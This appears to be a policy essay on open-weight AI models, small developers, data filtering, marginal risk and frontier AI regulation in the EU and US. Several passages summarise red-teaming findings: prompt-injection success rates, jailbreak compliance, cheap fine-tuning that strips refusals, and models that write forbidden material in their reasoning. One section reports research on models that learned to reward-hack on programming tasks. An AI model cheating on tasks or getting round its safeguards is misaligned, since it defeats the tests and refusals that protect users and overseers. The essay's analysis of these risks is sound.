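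A developer that does well on one test may do badly on another. Google's newest models had middling results for cheating but were among the best at resisting prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time.

Other comparisons mostly favour closed models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The cloud company Ubicloud more recently found that the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.8 held up much better than those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The open models sometimes refused in their final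 answer after writing out the forbidden material in their reasoning. Both testers have a stake in the results, since the US government competes with China and Ubicloud sells computing. But their results agree with each other and with Gray Swan's.

None of this evidence covers developers such as a hospital or a ten-person team. A small developer could weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) found that further training on harmless examples could make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters might never notice such a change, although a basic safety test before and after fine-tuning would cost it only a few thousand dollars.

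### Released weights stay released

A court can order Hugging Face to remove a model's weights, but it can't find every copy on a private disk. Meta faced this problem in 2023, when it offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and someone put the weights on a file-sharing network within about a week.

Published weights also carry only some of the developer's protections. A closed service typically has filters that check requests and answers, staff who look for suspicious accounts, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Only the training to refuse comes with the weights, and someone who downloads them can undo it. Developers add refusals in post-training, after the model has learned about chemistry, biology and programming, and more training can weaken the refusals while leaving that knowledge in place. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most of the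 refusals from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start is a more robust approach. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and performed just as well on unrelated subjects. Filtering increased the computing needed by less than 1 per cent.

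The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Extra training of that length also takes little compute for a small model, so the protection comes from how hard it is to find and assemble the missing text. Filters also misclassify some text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) try to get around this by training a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in certain parameters, which the developer then deletes. They have shown that this works in small models.

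Filtering is much less promising for cybersecurity. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, so a developer that removed everything useful to attackers would also make the model bad at programming. Only a group that pretrains a model from scratch can filter its pretraining data. If the developers of the few most popular base models did this, thousands of adapted models would inherit the protection, which is one advantage of having most models descend from a few base models.

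### Are small developers' models dangerous at all?

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that everyone in the debate about open models keeps it shallow to suit their own goals. Artzi names two events that made the debate more urgent in July 2026: the attack on Hugging Face and a set of Chinese open models that seemed to close much of the gap with the leaders. The attack shows that closed developers can cause harm too, and the Chinese models weaken the usual reply that other developers' models are too weak to matter.

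That reply is still right about models that small groups train from scratch. Apertus, Covenant-72B and Marin's Snowball are all well behind the frontier, and earlier closed models with similar abilities didn't cause a catastrophe. Many developers can also find users without building more capable models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models are capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

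This argument is less convincing for small groups that adapt someone else's weights. CAISI found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, though it could not reproduce the programming results Z.ai claimed. GLM-5.2 was probably the model Z.ai released in June 2026, which would put it about six months behind. Anthropic released Fable 5, which is unusually skilled at hacking, that same month. If the lag stays at six months, anyone will be able to download a model with Fable 5's general ability around the end of 2026. Hacking skill may spread faster or more slowly than general ability, but the floor in the unilateralist calculation won't keep small groups out for long.

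### Compared with what?

Defenders of open models argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if a web search brings up the same instructions. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They found that most studies of misuse hadn't compared open models with what was already available, so they couldn't show whether the models increased the risk.

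OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with existing models before releasing them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI took this as a reason to go ahead with the release. Anthropic's defence of Fable in June 2026 relied on the same kind of comparison.

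Marginal risk is a sound way to judge a single release, and it suggests that the hundredth model at a given level of ability does little harm. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up. Suppose a rule allows any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by less than 2 percentage points. Ten releases that each add 1.5 points would all pass, and together they would add 15. Marginal risk also puts most of the responsibility on the first developer to publish weights at a new level of ability. In 2026 that is usually a large Chinese company, so limiting the number of small developers would do little to prevent these first releases.

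### What outsiders do with open models

Published weights also help people who study safety. Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a team that wanted to build on this finding but had neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training. They couldn't tell whether the result applied to other models, so they repeated the experiment with openly available tools.

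Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on programming tasks that were easy to cheat on. The models learned to cheat, and also cheated on quite different tasks, but they didn't develop the more extreme misbehaviour. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this important qualification to Anthropic's result using closed models.

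Researchers can do many of these experiments on a year-old model, and a developer could give selected teams supervised access to a newer one. Supervised access would be a reasonable compromise for the most dangerous models, though the developer would again choose who checks its work. The research benefits are therefore a strong argument for having some capable open models, but a much weaker one for publishing every model immediately.

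### Too cheap to control?

Keeping powerful AI limited to a few developers may become impractical. A Vox article, *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), describes three models that Chinese companies released or previewed in June and July. Z.ai's model did nearly as well as the second-best American models in independent tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly beat all but the newest versions of Claude and ChatGPT, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max reportedly trailed only Fable. All three cost far less to use than their American rivals. The article argues that if cheaper competitors can keep overtaking the leaders, no company will be able to keep the technology or its profits to itself for long.

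The price of using a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates that using a model of a given ability cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as it had a year earlier. At that rate, a job that costs $900 now would cost $1 in two years. By Karpathy's figures, the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper use spreads a dangerous ability to more people only if somebody has already trained a model that has it and lets them use it freely.

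Lower profits could make the race safer, because teams would lose less by coming second. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026), an opinion article, proposes that both countries treat civilian AI as a global public good and that their leading developers cooperate on safety. In the race model, this would lower the enmity *e*. But cheaper AI would also bring in more competitors at the front. When no team knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster depends on *e* multiplied by *n*, so halving the enmity and doubling the number of equal teams leaves that chance unchanged. Lower profits might also leave less money for safety work. The article also predicts that both governments will continue their own national security programmes. Much of the rivalry would therefore remain even if nobody made money from AI.

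If control over a new ability lasts only months, defenders need to use those months well. In cybersecurity, a company that gets a powerful model before the public does can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software. Having several different models helps, since one may find a flaw that another misses, although attackers will eventually have the same choice of models. Getting repairs to everyone takes longer. A software maker may fix a flaw in a week, but a hospital with old equipment may take a year to install the repair, so a six-month lead would protect only the software maker.

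Spreading models widely is a poorer defence against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a program. Giving doctors a hundred more helpful models wouldn't make up for one that helped someone start an epidemic. Filtering training data is most useful here, along with checks outside AI, such as DNA synthesis companies screening their orders.

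## Can governments oversee many developers?

DNA screening works regardless of who made the model, but most AI law imposes duties on developers. Governments can probably oversee many developers if they can identify the few whose models might cause a disaster. Most laws identify these developers by training compute, which is becoming a less reliable guide.

### Why large developers are easier to watch

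By 2030 a frontier training run may need five gigawatts of power, enough for New York City, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Nobody can hide a building that uses that much electricity. Companies can spread a run over several sites, but researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that this makes little difference to oversight, because only around a dozen companies own enough data centres. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of computing power from them.

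Regulators can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas testers can't find out what the model can do until it exists. A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens in advance, so regulators can estimate the total using the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

A small agency can also oversee a few developers more easily than many. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. If a thorough inspection takes four people three months, a unit that size could do 36 a year by doing nothing else. Five developers that each release four major models a year would need 20 inspections, but fifty would need 200.

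The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about CAISI, the American testing centre. A rule that models must pass a test before release works only as well as the tester's capacity allows. The paper suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That advantage would shrink if there were more frontier developers.

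### Where the law draws its lines

One of the EU AI Act's two compute thresholds helps determine which models count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider, the organisation that puts it on the EU market, must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation but still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

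The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", whether it is open or closed. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross that threshold, and must test the model, reduce serious risks, report accidents and protect the weights from theft. The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a dangerous model below the threshold.

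The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

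California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. Which companies the law should cover is still an open question.

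New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two tests and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus around safety plans that developers write and publish themselves.

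At $2 per H100-hour and 25 per cent utilisation, 10²³ FLOP costs about $225,000, 10²⁵ about $22 million and 10²⁶ about $225 million. The table shows how each place's rules would classify the training runs described earlier if their makers offered the models there.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3 × 10²² | Below both lines | Not covered |
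| Marin Snowball | 1.2 × 10²³ | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties | Not covered |
| A frontier-scale run | 5 × 10²⁶ | Systemic-risk duties | Covered, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |

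Every university or non-profit model in the table falls below the thresholds that trigger heavy regulatory duties. Apertus comes closest, and a model of the same size trained on 60 per cent more text would cross the EU's upper threshold.

Most small makers adapt somebody else's model. Under a separate EU rule, they become providers only if their own training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Olmo 3, a third would cost about $800,000, far more than a hospital would spend on adding an adapter. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that small modifications shouldn't bring the full burden. But if Kimi really accounted for only a quarter of the compute in Cursor's Composer 2, Cursor used three times as much as the original and would be a provider in its own right.

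If the original developer keeps its compute secret and a modifier can't estimate it, the modifier's limit for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. That is about $75,000 of computing. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, this limit is a thirtieth of what it would be if the developer disclosed the figure. Modifiers that cross the limit normally have to document only their own changes. But those that cross it by modifying a systemic-risk model take on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

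### Does training compute still measure danger?

A rule based on compute alone would regulate GPT-4, from 2023, more strictly than DeepSeek V3, a better model released less than two years later. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the EU's upper compute threshold. DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

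Such cases will become more common as training gets more efficient. Patel and Han measured about a 44-fold efficiency gain in public training methods over six years. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in about three and a half years.

Distillation weakens the link further, because a student model gains abilities that its developer didn't have to discover. The EU guidelines count the computing used to generate artificial training data, but the amount is usually small. If a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters generated the 26 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude, it would use about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a two-thousandth of the upper line.

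Post-training is a smaller problem in principle, since both the EU and California count later training toward their compute thresholds. But a FLOP spent on well-designed practice tasks may improve a model's hacking skills far more than a FLOP spent on ordinary web text, and both count equally toward a threshold.

A model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to run it afterwards. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem 1 per cent of the time, and a test can recognise a correct solution. Someone who lets the model try 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one correct solution. The user pays for those attempts, perhaps years after the developer reported its training compute.

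The EU threshold also covers many models that are no longer exceptional. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Raising it would spare those companies and free inspectors to focus on the strongest models, but even more of the efficient models would fall below it.

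A law could instead define the models it covers by what they can do. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a bill from US senator Mark Warner does this and would also cover systems that combine several models. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether such a law applies to it. A government could use compute to decide which models to test first, then use the test results to decide which duties apply. The EU's power to add or remove individual models comes close to this, but it depends on having enough staff to notice a dangerous model below the threshold.

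### Who answers for a pooled run?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policymakers often confuse. In one, a single company trains a model across several of its own sites. In the other, many people contribute computers and no central organisation is in charge. The largest pooled training runs so far fall between the two, because contributors supplied the chips but a company such as Covenant AI made the decisions.

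| | One company, several sites | Many contributors, one coordinator | Many contributors, no coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the developer? | The company | Probably the coordinator | Unclear |
| Who reports a serious accident? | The company | The coordinator, if it finds out | Perhaps nobody |
| Whom can a court order to stop training? | The company | The coordinator | Each contributor separately |
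| Whom can it order to stop running the model? | The company, if it kept the weights | Everyone with a copy, once the weights are public | Everyone running a copy or a part |

Under EU guidelines, most current projects have an identifiable provider. When a group develops a model together, the provider is typically its coordinator, or sometimes the group itself. A site that only hosts the files doesn't become the provider. Covenant AI would therefore most likely be the provider if it offered its model in the EU.

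American definitions are less clear. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, defines a frontier developer as any entity that has "trained, or initiated training of" a large enough model. The company that starts a pooled run clearly qualifies, but a court might have to decide whether each of seventy contributors had also "trained" the model, although most of them would know nothing about its risks.

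Without a coordinator, nobody has complete records of a training run or can switch it off. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which the computers check one another's work and carry on when some of them fail. No project had fully achieved this when they wrote in 2025, but some were aiming for it. Kryś and colleagues also found that people in the field recognised the lack of an off switch but had no clear solution.

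The problem is still small in practice. Covenant-72B was trained with about a twentieth of the compute needed to reach the EU's upper threshold and a two-hundredth of that needed to reach the American one. Pooled training runs have grown more slowly since Epoch AI's forecast, but if they returned to their earlier twentyfold annual growth, they would reach the EU threshold in about a year and the American one in less than two. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI depend on pooled training staying far behind the frontier.

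Reinforcement learning suits machines spread across different sites, so a shift towards it could make large facilities less necessary. Transformer quotes Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warning that nobody yet understood this kind of training well.

Kryś and colleagues don't recommend banning pooled training. Pooled training could let people train on private records without handing them over, and give countries an alternative to a few large companies. They suggest judging it by its marginal risk, and think governments may not need to intervene if the models it produces stay well behind the frontier and society has time to build defences. A sensible first step would be to require every large pooled run to name a legally responsible coordinator. This would place almost no burden on an honest project, but it wouldn't help with a network whose members ignored the law.

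### When rules keep newcomers out

Compliance is partly a fixed cost, like pretraining. Suppose the EU's basic duties cost $200,000 in legal and technical work. That would be almost a fifth of the computing bill for Covenant-72B but only 0.02 per cent of the bill for a frontier-scale run. The startup with a $10 million model would have to sell another 200 billion tokens to pay for it. Fines can weigh more heavily on small developers as well. The EU's maximum is whichever of its two limits is higher, so a company with little revenue could in principle face a €15 million fine, more than the computing for any of the public or non-profit models in the table. (The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small group is unlikely to face the maximum.)

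Exempting small developers reduces this burden but can miss dangerous ones. A company could raise $5 billion from investors, train a frontier model and sell nothing, and it would escape any rule based on revenue alone. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to an earlier federal draft, which, according to ArcaMax, required only developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety plan.

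The July version of the FRONTIER Act tries to close the gap by looking at spending too. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly audit |
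| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also hire a licensed verifier to keep checking whether the precautions are good enough |

This protects small groups well, since none of them comes close to 10²⁶ FLOP. But a rich company with no sales would still avoid the two upper tiers. The July version lets the regulator raise the thresholds but has no provision for lowering them. If training keeps getting more efficient, a developer could train a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the regulator would need Congress to change the law.

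A freeze on AI development could protect the leaders more than any paperwork requirement. Allyn reported in September 2026 that critics expected a slowdown to hurt smaller firms, but the effect depends on what the government freezes. If it bans new runs above 10²⁶ FLOP when the leader already has a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶, the leader can keep selling that model, and competitors can't legally use as much compute to match it. At the rate of improvement that Patel and Han's figures imply, competitors would need about two and a half years to reach the same level with 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, the ban would start to help them, because the leader could no longer win by using more compute. A limit on model capabilities instead of training compute would let competitors catch up to that limit from the start.

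A leading developer can benefit from lenient rules for itself as well as from costly rules that keep competitors out, so large companies don't always ask for strict regulation. In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that critics attacked as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill served the company's business interests and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release.

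### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding similar duties.

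| Bill | Who tests the models | Conditions for release | What a newcomer at the frontier would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The lightest rules, with costs that rise as it grows |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval for advanced models | A wait before its first sale |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards | Inspectors, liability and possible limits on growth |

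Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR could be the hardest on a new competitor. If a model stays competitive for a year and approval takes three months, the developer loses a quarter of the time it has to earn back the cost of training. An established company loses time too, but it can sell its previous model while it waits. A legal deadline for decisions would reduce this disadvantage.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would have the government do the testing itself. This could spare a newcomer the expense of hiring verifiers, but developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because the regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them. But a company in second place has to improve faster than the leader to catch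 up, so limiting every company to the same rate of improvement would preserve the leader's advantage. The regulator could avoid this by setting limits only for the most capable models.

Another weakness of the bill is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately. Some checks may begin sooner without Congress, since the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

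FRONTIER puts the least pressure on newcomers, and its July version also addressed the arbitrary way the government withdrew Fable. The government would have to give reasons for an emergency order and tell the developer how to get it lifted. A first order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. These protections would especially help a small company, which might not survive months without its only product.

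### Other ways to keep both variety and safety

Governments also have tools that don't depend on choosing a single threshold.

| Remedy | Effect on diversity | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing services | Small makers get tests they couldn't afford alone | More models get checked, but a bad test misleads everyone |
| Duties on cloud companies and hosts | Light for small groups, but the big clouds gain influence | Large runs are easier to notice |
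| Staged access to weights | Groups that adapt open models have to wait | Defenders get time to prepare |
| Liability with insurance | Makers of risky models may be unable to get cover | Developers have a reason to take care |
| Competition law | Newcomers get fairer access to customers and computing | Little direct effect, and it may hinder joint precautions |

**Shared testing** is the best fit for a field with many developers. A public service could run the same basic tests for a hospital as for a large company, and charge each according to its size. Supporters of FRONTIER prefer competition between private verifiers. In a statement from Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom calls for a market of independent verifiers who are accountable for results. Developers might, however, choose the most lenient verifier. The July version of FRONTIER would license verifiers and have Congress's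 auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

There are few cloud companies, so a government could ask them to check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing. This would barely affect a university that rents 250 chips. Transformer suggests that cloud companies should share such information through a government programme, but Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on identity checks was moving too slowly. Sites that host models could also require makers to name the base model they started from. If someone then found a serious flaw in a popular base model, the site could warn everyone who had built on it. Neither measure would cover copies of models on private machines.

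Under **staged access**, a developer first gives a new model to people who defend software or study safety, and publishes the weights some months later. Small groups that adapt open models would fall behind by the length of the delay, so governments should reserve staged access for models that tests show to be unusually dangerous. Independent researchers and small companies would also need a fair way to get early access, or the delay would give the largest firms another advantage.

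**Liability** works badly for a developer with little money. If a company worth $10 million causes $1 billion in damage, it can pay only 1 per cent, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer that expected a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 billion loss would charge at least $1 million a year, but at 0.001 per cent the premium could be closer to $10,000. A small group with a harmless model would then pay little, which makes insurance fairer than a fixed compliance cost. However, insurers have almost no record of AI disasters on which to base prices, and courts would still have to decide whether to blame the maker of a base model or the group that adapted it. The Institute for Security and Technology relies on liability to enforce the other duties in its proposal, but leaves others to work out the legal standard.

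Competition law could stop a cloud company from favouring its own models or buying up every promising rival. It does not stop a new developer from being careless, and it can hinder companies from agreeing on safety measures. If the five leading companies agreed to delay their next models until they had better safeguards, they might break rules against rivals agreeing to limit what they sell. A competition authority could approve such an agreement in advance if it covered only safety, had an end date and included no terms on prices. Smaller developers should have a say before the authority approves it, because the pause might come with conditions that only the leaders can meet.
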